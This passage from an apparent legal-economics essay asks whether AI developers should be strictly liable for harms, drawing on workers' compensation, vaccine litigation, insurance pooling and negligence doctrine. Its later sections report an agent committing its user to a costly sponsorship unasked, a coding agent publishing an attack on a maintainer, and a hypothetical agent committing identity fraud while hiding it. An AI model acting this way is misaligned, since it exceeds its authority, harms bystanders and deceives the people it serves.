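| Coal | 10 jobs, 23 states, 1911–1922 | −2.16% | $1.72 |
| Lumber | 10 jobs, 23 states, seven years between 1910 and 1923 | −1.60% | $1.04 |
| Unionized building trades | 13 occupations, 77 cities, 1907–1913 | −0.33%, not statistically distinguishable from zero | None |

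Employers probably paid about $1.67 in insurance premiums for each dollar of expected benefits, with the extra 67 cents covering the insurer's costs. Coal miners, who gave up $1.72 in wages per dollar of expected benefits, therefore paid for the whole policy, while lumber workers paid for a little over 60 percent of it. The amounts depend on the statistical model, and a second version gives $2.50 for coal and 69 cents for lumber. Fishback and Kantor think that unions protected the building workers. In their main model, nonunion miners lost $2.68 per dollar of benefits and union miners lost 44 cents, but in the second model this difference disappears when all the years are included.

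Employers that couldn't raise their prices passed the cost on to workers through lower wages. One Washington employer predicted this at the time, because "Washington will have to compete with Oregon, Montana, Idaho, and even California." An AI developer with rivals exempt from liability would also try to recover the cost from wages, but it may have less success than a coal mine did because its engineers can often move to another employer.

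Vaccines are closer to AI, since a manufacturer sells the product and the injured person sues it. In *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, Manning (1994) studied the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine (DTP) during a wave of lawsuits over brain injuries. According to counts that Polinsky and Shavell take from the study, suits against DTP makers rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. Manning compared DTP with the diphtheria and tetanus vaccine (DT), which lacks only the pertussis component. That component costs little to make and was the target of the suits.

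*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) tracks the prices of two vaccines, DTP and DT, from 1975 to 1995. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents. The prices stayed close until 1982 and then diverged sharply, and by 1986 the gap made up nearly 96 percent of the DTP price. In 1988 a federal program took over most claims, paying victims from a tax on each dose. By 1995 the pre-tax price of DTP had fallen 34 percent after inflation, while the price of DT had risen slightly.

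When a product's price rises and falls with lawsuits while the price of a near-identical product stays steady, that is good evidence that buyers paid for liability, but weaker evidence of how much of the cost they paid. Manning attributes the whole price gap to liability, which assumes that makers passed the full cost on to buyers instead of measuring the share they passed on. Testimony by the president of Lederle, one of the makers, suggests that the gap had other causes too. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that a congressman asked why a dose that cost 20 cents sold for $2.80. The president put liability at "say 30-40%" of sales and gave expansion and research as other reasons. The price later peaked at $11.40, so liability's share may have grown after the testimony.

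Lederle's later statements fit Manning's account better. Pink Sheet reported that in 1988 the company was adding an explicit liability surcharge of $2.62 to every dose. By late 1990 it had cut its price by 52 percent from the peak, and its chief executive attributed every cut to fewer lawsuits and the federal program. However, Lederle had an interest in telling a federal commission that the program was working. The same Pink Sheet report quotes Merck, which also welcomed the "improved litigation climate" but had raised the price of its measles, mumps and rubella vaccine from $15.15 to $24.11 since 1986. Merck said it had never added a specific liability premium.

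Parents could also hardly refuse DTP. By 2010 all fifty states required these vaccinations for schoolchildren, and buyers with no substitute will pay most of any new cost. Many uses of AI are easier to give up, but uncertainty about future claims would probably affect AI prices as it did vaccine prices. The tax Congress set to cover expected injuries was $4.56 a dose, well below the 1986 price of $11.40 for a vaccine that had cost cents to make. Part of the difference is that the federal program capped some awards. But makers facing a hundredfold rise in lawsuits also had to guess how many more would come. AI developers with little claims history would have to guess too, and might charge customers for the uncertainty on top of the harm.

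### Buying insurance and paying for strangers

When the victims are the customers, a liability surcharge works as compulsory insurance. Each widget buyer pays an extra dollar and gets a claim to compensation worth a dollar on average. If buyers understand and value this claim, the widget is worth a dollar more to them, so the seller can raise the price by the full dollar without losing customers. In the model that Philipson and colleagues use, fully informed buyers purchase as much as before. Even the monopolist, who could otherwise pass on only half of a cost increase, passes on the full dollar.

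Buyers may not value the insurance that liability builds into a product's price. Manning (1996), in *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers?*, tested whether parents wanted vaccines more once a large expected payout came with them. They did not, and demand may have fallen. Manning concludes that consumers put no value on the insurance and estimates that, because of the change in liability, about a million fewer children were properly immunized against polio and the DTP diseases by 1985. Parents may not have known what a court might award them, in which case they would have seen the higher price as a tax. The result does not show that the payouts were worthless to the families who received them.

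Coal and lumber workers seem to have gained from the insurance they were forced to buy. Kantor and Fishback argue that workers had found it hard to buy enough accident cover, so the new benefits were worth having even at the price of lower wages. Households in states with compensation laws also kept much less in savings against a bad year. Compulsory insurance helps people who wanted cover and couldn't get it, but tort law also makes them pay for cover that few people choose. About half of the money in tort awards is for losses such as pain and suffering, according to Polinsky and Shavell, and ordinary insurance generally doesn't cover those.

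The clinic never bought the agent that harmed it. If the developer compensates the clinic and raises prices, customers who benefit from the agent are paying for damage to someone who got no benefit. The customers get no insurance in return, so they are no more willing to pay than before, and how much of the cost the developer can pass on again depends on the elasticities of supply and demand. Rivals exempt from liability matter most here, because customers who might pay extra to have their own losses covered have no selfish reason to pay extra to have the clinic's covered.

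The case for making customers pay is nonetheless stronger here. An economic overview on FindLaw argues that consumers both pay for product liability and benefit from it, so the rule should be the one they would prefer. By that reasoning, Manning's finding, if it is right, is a strong argument against compulsory insurance for customers. But it isn't an argument against compensating the clinic, because what customers would buy for themselves is irrelevant to what they should pay for damage to others. Coleman's fairness argument applies directly to the clinic.

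Paying customers and bystanders overlap more as more people use AI. A clinic that subscribes to the same model for its letters is a bystander to the deletion, but it also pays part of the surcharge. If nearly everyone subscribed, paying for strangers would turn back into something like mutual insurance.

### Poorer customers and smaller awards

George Priest, a law professor at Yale, objected in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987) that providing insurance through product prices disadvantages the poor. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, makes the same argument more bluntly. Every buyer pays the same premium as part of the price, so it takes a larger share of a small income, like a sales tax. Courts base much of an award on lost earnings, so poorer victims collect less. They are also less likely to sue.

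Suppose a developer has two equally large groups of subscribers. Members of the first earn $30,000 a year and members of the second earn $150,000. Each subscriber has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that costs them a year's earnings. The average award is $90,000, so the developer adds $9 to everyone's annual fee. The expected award is $3 for a subscriber in the first group and $15 for one in the second, so each poorer subscriber effectively pays $6 toward a richer subscriber's cover. An ordinary disability insurer would charge the first group less because it expects to pay them less, but a developer that sells one subscription at one price can't.

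A legislature can avoid much of this by fixing damages in a schedule. New Jersey's workers' compensation law of 1911, which Fishback and Kantor describe, gave the family of a worker killed on the job 45 percent of his weekly wage for up to 300 weeks, with a minimum of $5 and a maximum of $10 a week. A man earning $40 a week made five times as much as one earning $8, but his family received only twice as much. The federal vaccine program goes further and caps the payment for a death at $250,000. If both groups of subscribers received $90,000 for the injury, each would get coverage worth the $9 they paid.

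Schedules can also help more people get compensation. In a 1915 survey of families who had lost a worker, only 2.9 percent in Ohio and 9.4 percent in Connecticut had received nothing under the new laws, far fewer than under negligence. But scheduled payments match actual losses less accurately. The subscriber who earns $150,000 now has $60,000 in uncompensated losses, and a developer that pays the same sum for every injury has less reason to care which injuries are worst. A flat $9 is also still a larger share of the smaller income.

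The objection applies well to AI sold by flat subscription, but less well to other ways of paying for it. Under usage pricing, the businesses that run the most agents pay most of the surcharge. Free users, who are probably poorer on average than subscribers, would be covered without paying anything, for as long as the developer kept the free tier. A poor bystander may collect less than a rich one for the same injury, but has paid no premium.

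## Whether victims' own insurance or public schemes spread losses better

Premise 4 of the cost-spreading argument is that no other arrangement would spread losses better than developer liability. As Posner's objection showed, liability adds little if the clinic already has a cyber policy that pays for restoring deleted records. The premise therefore depends on how well insured the victims of AI accidents are, and also on cost, because compensating people through the courts is expensive.

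### The cost of delivering a dollar

In most studies of American tort suits, victims receive less than half of what defendants pay. Lawyers, experts and insurers' staff get the rest. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) collected the estimates below in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. The last column converts each estimate into overhead per dollar of compensation. For example, if victims receive 40 cents of each dollar paid, the other 60 cents is overhead, or $1.50 per dollar received.

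| Claims studied | Victims' share of each dollar paid | Overhead per dollar received |
|---|---|---|
| Tort suits in Texas | 57 cents | 75 cents |
| All torts, national survey | 46 cents | $1.17 |
| Asbestos, two studies | 42 and 37 cents | $1.38 and $1.70 |
| Medical malpractice | 40 cents | $1.50 |
| Product liability | 40 cents | $1.50 |

Polinsky and Shavell estimate that the tort system incurs about one dollar of overhead for every dollar victims receive. They note that some of the studies leave out insurers' administrative costs, the litigants' own time or the cost of running the courts. The studies are also old, and none covers AI. Suits under strict liability should be cheaper because they would skip the argument over whether the developer took reasonable care. But victims would still need experts to show what the model did, and more victims would sue.

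In the earlier example of a victim with $200,000, spreading a $150,000 loss stops being worthwhile once overhead passes about 85 cents per dollar of compensation, and spreading a $180,000 loss once it passes about $1.56. With overhead of a dollar, a lawsuit over the larger loss still increases total utility, but a lawsuit over the smaller one reduces it. If *s* is the share of wealth lost and *h* the overhead per dollar, the break-even point under logarithmic utility is where

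−ln(1 − *s*) = *s*(1 + *h*).

With *h* = 1, this gives *s* ≈ 0.80, so the victim has to lose about four-fifths of everything they own before a lawsuit is worth its cost as a way of spreading losses.

That threshold depends on the utility function. Polinsky and Shavell's calculations use a curve that bends more sharply, on which the utility of wealth *y* is −1/*y*. The break-even condition is then *h* = *s*/(1 − *s*), so with overhead of a dollar, spreading breaks even when the victim loses only half of their wealth. The table gives the smallest loss worth spreading under each assumption, again for someone with $200,000.

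| Overhead per dollar received | Smallest loss worth spreading, logarithmic utility | Smallest loss worth spreading, Polinsky and Shavell's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $35,000 | $18,000 |
| 20 cents | $63,000 | $33,000 |
| $1.00 | $159,000 | $100,000 |
| $1.50 | $179,000 | $120,000 |

On either assumption, cost-spreading is a good reason to sue over ruinous losses but not over small ones. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a leaking water heater that causes $100 of damage. Someone with a 1 percent chance of that loss would pay only 0.05 percent more than the expected payout to insure against it.

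### What health and property insurance already cover

These thresholds assume that without a lawsuit the victim bears the whole loss, but many victims don't. Using figures from the mid-2000s, Polinsky and Shavell report that about 85 percent of Americans had health insurance, 78 percent of families had life insurance and 96 percent of homeowners had property insurance. Only a third of the workforce, or somewhat more, had disability cover, and only 43 percent of renters had renters' insurance.

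Insurance usually pays for the most urgent needs first, so a damages award on top of it is worth less per dollar. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, someone with $200,000 has a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000. Insurance would cover $60,000 of the loss, and a lawsuit would cover the other $40,000. This person would pay up to $1,480.52 for the insurance, or 147 percent more than its expected payout of $600. They would pay up to $499.12 for the lawsuit's share, only 25 percent more than its expected payout of $400. That is too little to justify a system with 100 percent overhead.

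If the same person had no insurance, however, they would pay about $1,980 for full cover with an expected payout of $1,000, assuming the same utility curve. A tort system with a dollar of overhead for every dollar paid out would therefore almost break even. Polinsky and Shavell's case against liability as insurance is strong for people who already have good cover but much weaker for people without it.

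When victims are insured, their insurer can often recover what it paid them from the damages, a right called subrogation. If insurance has covered the whole of a $100,000 loss and the defendant settles for $75,000, the insurer can keep the full $75,000. In the clinic's case, a cyber insurer could use the developer's liability to recover its payout. The doctors would gain nothing directly, though policyholders might eventually get some of the money through lower premiums, and there would still be legal fees to pay.

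Goldberg and Zipursky's *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) argues in reply that insurance leaves larger gaps than this suggests. Polinsky and Shavell show how many Americans have each kind of policy, but not how well those policies cover the people who bring product suits. In Goldberg and Zipursky's hypothetical, a driver named Jones breaks his shoulder when his car's defective brakes fail. He has $35,000 in medical bills and property damage, of which insurance pays $30,000, and he loses $65,000 in income that no policy covers. He settles for $60,000. His lawyer takes $20,000 and his insurer $10,000, so Jones keeps $30,000 and is still $40,000 short. Even so, they find it hard to see how $30,000 could be unimportant to him. They add that people often lack insurance because they can't afford it, so being uninsured doesn't show that someone places little value on compensation.

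Jones's story shows that damages can matter even to someone with insurance, but not that a lawsuit is a good way to deliver the money. If Jones has $200,000 in wealth, spreading his $70,000 of uninsured losses justifies overhead of only about 23 cents per dollar under logarithmic utility, or 54 cents under Polinsky and Shavell's utility function. If he has $80,000, it justifies at least $1.38. Goldberg and Zipursky allow that another system might compensate victims more cheaply, but treat this as a separate and familiar objection. A defender of premise 4 has to answer it.

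Their main argument for product liability is instead that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account. They stress that even "strict" product liability requires a defect, so this argument helps a clinic less when its losses come from a careful developer's well-tested model.

Polinsky and Shavell aim their criticism at liability to customers. They think the case for liability to strangers, such as pedestrians hit by a pizza parlor's delivery van, is stronger, because buyers won't punish a company for hurting other people. The clinic is a stranger in this sense. But their reasons concern safety and accurate prices, and they consider liability to strangers just as weak a way to compensate people as liability to customers.

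### Why an insurance pool can fall apart

Priest's 1987 article objects that prices are a bad way to sell insurance. Insurers reduce risk partly by pooling independent losses. If each subscriber to an AI service has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $150,000, the expected cost is $15 per subscriber. With 10,000 subscribers, the actual cost per subscriber has a standard deviation of about $15, so a bad year could easily double it. With a million subscribers, the standard deviation falls to $1.50. *A Principled Approach to Insurance Law* (Priest 2015), which received a grant from an insurers' association, argues that this reduction in risk separates real insurance from moving losses around.

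But a pool also has to keep its members, and insurers do this partly by charging people with similar risks similar premiums. A developer that charges everyone the same price can't do this. Suppose an AI agent has equal numbers of light, moderate and heavy users, whose expected losses from its mistakes are $6, $24 and $120 a year, respectively. Each subscriber values the agent at $40 a year more than its current price, and values the right to compensation at its expected payout. The developer becomes liable for all these losses and adds the average, $50 a year, to the subscription price.

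| Round | Subscribers | Surcharge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light, moderate and heavy users | $50 | Light users pay $50 for cover worth $6. They are $44 worse off, so they cancel. |
| 2 | Moderate and heavy users | $72 | Moderate users pay $72 for cover worth $24. They are $48 worse off, so they cancel. |
| 3 | Heavy users | $120 | Heavy users pay $120 for cover worth $120, so they stay. |

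This process is called adverse selection. Heavy users now share losses only with one another, and the other two groups have given up a product they valued. The Mackinac Center gives a similar example, in which owners of brick houses leave the pool if an insurer charges them the same premium as owners of wooden houses.

The pool in the example collapses only because the agent is worth so little more than its price. If everyone valued it at $100 above the price, nobody would cancel. Siegelman (2004) explains how an average premium can leave an insurer with only bad risks, but thinks courts and scholars exaggerate how often this happens. Priest blamed the liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s on the unraveling of insurance pools. During that crisis, for example, insurers cut the city of Hartford's cover from $31 million to $4 million, according to *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis*. But *The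 Causes of the Insurance Crisis* finds that no single explanation fully accounts for the crisis.

Hanson and Logue (1990), in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, reverse Priest's argument. They interviewed people in the insurance industry and found that health and life insurers rarely adjust premiums to the products people use, with a few exceptions such as cigarettes. One reason is that insurers can't watch what their customers do. If a can of tuna carried ten cents of expected harm, an insurer would have to ask how many cans each customer planned to eat, and heavy tuna eaters would have a reason to understate the number. A manufacturer could instead add ten cents to the price of each can. Another reason is that competitors can copy the results of any research an insurer does. An insurer that paid to find out which lawnmowers are safest would reveal the answer in its premiums.

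Hanson and Logue also doubt that manufacturers' pools are as mixed as Priest assumes. Golfers probably earn more than bowlers, and companies design products for particular kinds of customer. Their best example is Priest's own observation that carmakers facing liability for off-road accidents began to sell four-wheel-drive station wagons to people who only wanted to get through snow. AI developers can do the same with separate plans for translation and for agents, or with usage pricing, whereas health insurers are unlikely to ask customers which chatbot they use or how often.

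Priest also complained that compensation through tort law has no deductible, so victims have less reason to be careful. Hanson and Logue answer that a lawsuit still leaves part of the loss with the victim. If a victim has $10,000 of harm, an 80 percent chance of winning and $3,000 in legal costs, the expected recovery is 0.8 × ($10,000 − $3,000) = $5,600, and the remaining $4,400 works like a deductible. This is a fair answer about carelessness, but it weakens the case for using tort law to spread losses, because victims still bear part of the loss.

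Hanson and Logue's main point also supports accurate prices more than it supports cost-spreading. A health insurer that charges everyone the same premium, whether or not they use chatbots, spreads chatbot injuries over more people than any one developer could, which should satisfy someone who cares only about spreading. They also set aside how administrative costs differ between liability rules, so they don't answer Polinsky and Shavell's objection about the dollar of overhead.

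### Losses that ordinary policies leave out

The largest gap in victims' own insurance is lost income. Most of Jones's loss was lost income, and the figures above suggest that many American workers have no private disability insurance. Social Security pays only for severe, long-lasting disability. A patient who can't work for two years after following bad medical advice from a chatbot may have insurance that covers the hospital bill but none that replaces their salary. This loss is large and mostly financial, and nobody else is spreading it, so the patient's existing insurance does little to weaken premise 4.

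AI agents also cause losses that common household policies don't cover. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Neither health nor home insurance covers an unwanted contract, but a gap in insurance isn't always worth filling through the courts. For someone with $200,000, even a loss of the full $31,000 would justify overhead of only about 9 cents per dollar under logarithmic utility, or 18 cents under Polinsky and Shavell's utility function.

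Damage to a reputation is harder to classify. In another of Yao's cases, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. If such an attack ended someone's career, the lost earnings could be ruinous, and ordinary disability insurance wouldn't replace them because the victim would still be fit to work. If it caused only distress, there would be much less reason to spread the loss. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that a buyer who has to pay $1,000 extra for a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 award for pain and suffering is $365.84 worse off, because pain by itself doesn't usually increase a person's need for money. Goldberg and Zipursky object that people who won't pay full price for such cover might still pay something for it. Spreading does help with therapy bills and missed work, which are ordinary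 financial losses.

### Compensation without lawsuits

A legislature can fill these gaps without tort law. Workers' compensation, New Zealand's accident scheme and the US vaccine injury program all pay people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. *Reflections on Tort Reform* (1988) describes the usual bargain in workers' compensation and no-fault car insurance, in which nearly everyone is covered, but only for economic loss.

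| Scheme | Who funds it | What it pays | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort suits | Defendants, and through them customers, shareholders and workers | The full loss in principle, including pain and suffering | About $1 per dollar received |
| Workers' compensation | Employers, through insurance premiums, and partly workers through lower wages | Medical care and part of lost wages | About 67 cents per dollar of benefits in the early laws |
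| New Zealand's accident scheme | Levies on employers, earners and vehicle owners, plus general taxes | Treatment, 80 percent of lost earnings, and lump sums for permanent impairment | Usually put at about a tenth of spending |
| US vaccine injury program | A tax on each dose, now 75 cents per disease it prevents | Medical costs, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 each for pain and suffering or a death | The fund pays victims' lawyers separately, so victims keep their awards |

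Removing the need to prove fault doesn't automatically make compensation cheap. The 67-cent figure for workers' compensation, from Fishback and Kantor's study of the early laws, is not far below the 75 cents for Texas tort suits. New Zealand's scheme is much cheaper, probably because a single public body runs it and it covers injuries from almost any accident, which leaves less to dispute. In exchange, injured New Zealanders generally can't sue for compensation.

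The accident scheme would not help the clinic, because it covers personal injury and not lost data. But a patient hurt because the records were missing would get treatment and most of their lost earnings, without having to find out whether an AI agent, a nurse or a power cut was to blame. This is the most serious challenge to premise 4, because for bodily injury a general accident scheme spreads losses more widely than developers can, costs less to run and doesn't need a special rule for AI. The United States has no such scheme, and an American legislature deciding on an AI bill can't assume it will get one.

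A narrower option is a fund for AI injuries, financed by a levy on developers. Under the earlier assumption, Anthropic has to cover $2 billion of harm a year on revenue of $68 billion. If lawsuits carry a dollar of overhead for every dollar that reaches victims, delivering that $2 billion costs $4 billion, or about 6 percent of revenue. A fund with overhead of 20 cents per dollar could deliver it for $2.4 billion, or 3.5 percent of revenue, or could deliver $3.3 billion for the same $4 billion. A levy on the whole industry would also spread losses beyond one company's customers, and the fund could pay victims who know that an AI agent did the damage but can't tell whose it was.

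The 20-cent figure is an assumption and may be hard to achieve for AI harms. The vaccine program saves time by using an official table of injuries. If a listed injury appears within a set period after the shot, the program presumes the vaccine caused it. AI has no obvious equivalent. An activity log may show how files were deleted, but someone who lost money after following a chatbot's advice might have made the same mistake without it. Investigating every such claim would bring a fund's costs close to a court's, while paying without investigating would cover many losses that AI never caused. A fund would probably work best for a short list of large, easily verified harms, such as physical injuries and destroyed business records.

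The levy also needs a base. A tax per vaccine dose is simple because each dose carries a similar risk, but using AI to translate a letter doesn't carry the same risk as running an unsupervised agent. A levy on revenue would ignore that difference and would collect nothing from models that people download for free.

Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, propose something between a fund and a lawsuit for AI legal advice. Companies that sell it would carry insurance, which would compensate users through a predetermined process when the advice failed, and premiums would depend on how well each system performed. Amir and colleagues point out that people use these services because they can't afford a lawyer, so a right to sue is of little use to them. Many of the companies are also small, and one systematic error could cost more than they own. The proposal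 would spread losses among users, as the cost-spreading argument recommends, but mostly without courts.

### What AI companies and their customers can insure

*What is Insurance for Tort Law?* notes that insurance dominates the defense side of most tort litigation. Liability therefore spreads costs partly through the policies that companies can buy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer business policies that exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's exclusion would cover any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026.

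Correlated losses are part of the worry. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. The clinic's $300,000 claim would be ordinary for an insurer if it came alone.

Other, specialist insurers began selling policies for AI errors in 2025, generally with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. A limit of $25 million would cover more than 80 losses the size of the clinic's. Cristian Trout, who works for one of these insurers, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that even large companies whose shareholders already spread the risk buy cover because insurers are often better at preventing losses and handling claims.

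The largest developers hold little insurance for their size. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors, five times the $300 million reported for OpenAI's cover.

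This hardly matters for a claim like the clinic's, because a developer with billions in revenue can pay $300,000 without an insurer. The software firm that built the agent may not be able to. If its general policy excludes AI and it hasn't bought one that covers it, the clinic can collect only what the firm itself can pay.

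## Why AI developers in particular: reasons that involve no catastrophe

Suppose a burglar uses a search engine to find out when the clinic closes, breaks in, and steals $300,000 of equipment. The search company has hundreds of millions of users and could cover the loss for a small fraction of a cent per user. Hardly anyone thinks it should, but the premises of the cost-spreading argument apply to the search company about as well as they apply to an AI developer. If those premises justify strict liability for AI, they also justify it for search engines, kitchen knives, cars and anything else with enough buyers.

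A defender of the argument can reply that the agent deleted the clinic's files itself, whereas the search engine only helped a thief. Most people would agree that this difference matters, but it doesn't affect how well either company can spread a loss. Coca-Cola could probably spread the clinic's loss better than the AI developer could, even though Coca-Cola had nothing to do with the deletion. The argument is meant to show that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause, but it has no premise about why causing the harm matters.

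Coleman's objection is that being able to spread a loss doesn't show that one owes it. It rests on corrective justice, the duty to repair a wrong one has done to someone else. The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib adds that reasons such as cost-spreading apply to only one of the two parties. The developer has millions of customers and the clinic needs money, but neither fact gives this clinic a claim against this developer. Fletcher had already complained in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that writers on cost-spreading neglected the question of why the law should make some people, "and not their neighbors," pay for accidents.

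The objection is weaker against a public fund, because a legislature can tax people who have wronged nobody. But a levy on AI developers alone would still need a reason for choosing them. Advocates of strict liability have at least three reasons that don't depend on catastrophe: it would reduce accidents, help victims who can't prove carelessness, and be fair.

### Care and the amount of activity

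The standard economic case for strict liability comes from a model in Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In the simplest version, only the injurer can affect the risk. Shavell gives the example of taxis that sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, taxi drivers take due care and then owe nothing for the accidents that still happen. Fares leave out the cost of those accidents, so people take too many taxi rides and taxis hit too many pedestrians. Under strict liability, drivers take the same care because it costs less than the accidents it prevents, but fares rise by the expected cost of the remaining accidents, so people take only the rides that are worth their full cost.

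Shavell assumes that people are risk-neutral and that lawsuits cost nothing. Spreading a loss doesn't benefit risk-neutral people, so his argument doesn't depend on cost-spreading.

The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose an agent costs $20 a month to supply and does $12 of expected harm a month to strangers. Extra testing would cost $3 a month per customer and cut the harm to $6, so a court would consider skipping it careless. Developers compete, so the price equals their costs. Three customers value the agent at $40, $30 and $25 a month.

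| Rule | Extra testing | Price | Who buys | Total value minus all costs, including harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | $20 | All three | −$1 |
| Negligence | Yes | $23 | All three | $8 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $29 | The $40 and $30 customers | $12 |

Negligence liability gets the developer to test, but the third customer still pays $23 for something worth $25 to them. Strict liability prevents that sale, in which the customer gains $2 and strangers lose $6.

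This advantage disappears if compensation is expensive to deliver. If every dollar that reaches victims costs another dollar to deliver, as Polinsky and Shavell estimate for American tort suits, the price under strict liability rises to $35. Only the first customer buys, and the total falls to $5, lower than under negligence. With overhead of 20 cents per dollar the total is $9.80, and at 50 cents the two rules produce the same total. The example ignores what negligence suits cost, and the numbers are invented, but it shows that overhead is as much a problem for the activity-level argument as for cost-spreading.

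When the victims are customers, the argument depends on what they know about the risk. Diners who know how often restaurant meals cause food poisoning will take the risk into account, so in Shavell's model they eat out the right amount even under negligence. Diners who underestimate the risk eat out too often. Strict liability corrects this by adding the expected cost of the harm to the price, but only for losses that money can compensate. Shavell notes that people who underestimate a risk of death will still accept too much of it. Strict liability would therefore do less to correct the choices of families who don't realize that a chatbot could endanger a teenager.

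Victims can sometimes reduce the risk too. Shavell proves that when they can, no liability rule based on care and harm alone gives both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. If drivers are strictly liable to pedestrians who take due care, drivers drive the right amount but pedestrians walk too much. This problem is minor for the clinic, which can hardly keep fewer patient records. It should keep a backup, though, and a court could reduce its damages if it carelessly failed to.

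### Harm to strangers and what negligence courts ask

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and probably the best-known advocate of strict liability for advanced AI, contrasts users with strangers in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). People harmed while using an AI system can switch to a competitor or demand compensation. The clinic was never a customer, so it can't take its business elsewhere. Developers, deployers and users get the benefits of the agent while strangers bear part of the cost, which economists call an externality. Weil is very concerned about catastrophe and aims his proposal for punitive damages at it, but the externality argument also covers a $300,000 loss.

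Weil doubts that negligence can deal with this problem, because courts ask narrow questions. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way and ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system at all.

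Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong as a description of tort law. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. Courts excuse the unnecessary drive because ordinary social norms permit it, and Ramakrishnan sees no similar norm for releasing an AI system that might do something dangerous and unpredictable. He also found no case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

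He is probably right about the decision to release a model, but Shavell's argument also concerns how much people use a model after its release. In the example above, the agent does more good than harm even under negligence, so a jury would have no reason to condemn its release, and no jury would examine the third customer's subscription. Negligence courts can stop a developer from selling a product that nobody should sell, but they are much less able to reduce the use of a product that is priced slightly too low.

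Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that only strict liability gives developers much reason to look for precautions beyond well-established safety practices. This advantage is larger when those practices still allow a lot of harm. An AI developer can run all the standard tests and still release an agent that deletes a stranger's files, whereas a carmaker can meet the legal standard with brakes and airbags that engineers have refined for decades.

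The rest of the deterrence argument applies far beyond AI. Courts normally limit strict liability for dangerous activities to uncommon ones. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues against this limit, giving hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas as examples of common activities that tort law controls too weakly. By this reasoning AI developers should face strict liability, but so should many other businesses. (Shavell would subsidize activities that benefit outsiders, whereas Ramakrishnan treats such benefits as a reason to keep negligence.) Someone who accepts this wider conclusion can answer the objection that the argument proves too much, but still has not shown why AI should face a stricter rule than construction.

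### Proving carelessness from the outside

Weil gives an example that is harder for negligence law. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to steal people's identities through fraudulent emails, and it hides this from the user, who has been careful and has no way of finding out. To recover from the developer, the victims would have to identify a precaution it should have taken that would have prevented the fraud. They can't see how the developer trained or tested the model, and there may be no such precaution.

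Traynor raised the same difficulty in *Escola*, but it is worse with AI. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the experts who could tell a jury whether a developer was careful have worked for AI companies and may still own shares in them. Independent testing organizations depend on the companies for access to the models, and even academics have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but change how victims can prove it. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, the victim should be able to reach the jury without any other evidence of carelessness, and the jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction. He suggests that courts define a malfunction either as something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear safety expectation of the model's users or other people. In a stronger version, the developer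 would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. Many states already allow a similar inference in product cases, and the court in *Escola* allowed one under *res ipsa loquitur*.

*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) supports Ramakrishnan's expectation that courts will make causation easier to prove. Calabresi, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Under this rule, a victim who shows that a developer skipped an important safety test might not also have to show exactly what the test would have found.

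Requiring plaintiffs to prove carelessness benefits the public because it gives lawyers a reason to investigate. The complaint in *Raine* alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model a day before Google's. Lawyers would have less reason to look for such evidence if they could win without it, although they would still want it for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan recognizes that his own proposal also weakens this incentive, but he objects to making people with good claims spend more on litigation so that the public can learn something.

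The malfunction rule would probably help the identity thief's victims a great deal. It would help the clinic less. The deletion looks like a malfunction, so the clinic's case would reach the jury, but the developer could then use its test records to show that it had been careful. If the jury believed this, the clinic would get nothing. The rule would also be hard to apply to a chatbot that gave plausible but mistaken medical advice, since good doctors sometimes make the same mistakes.

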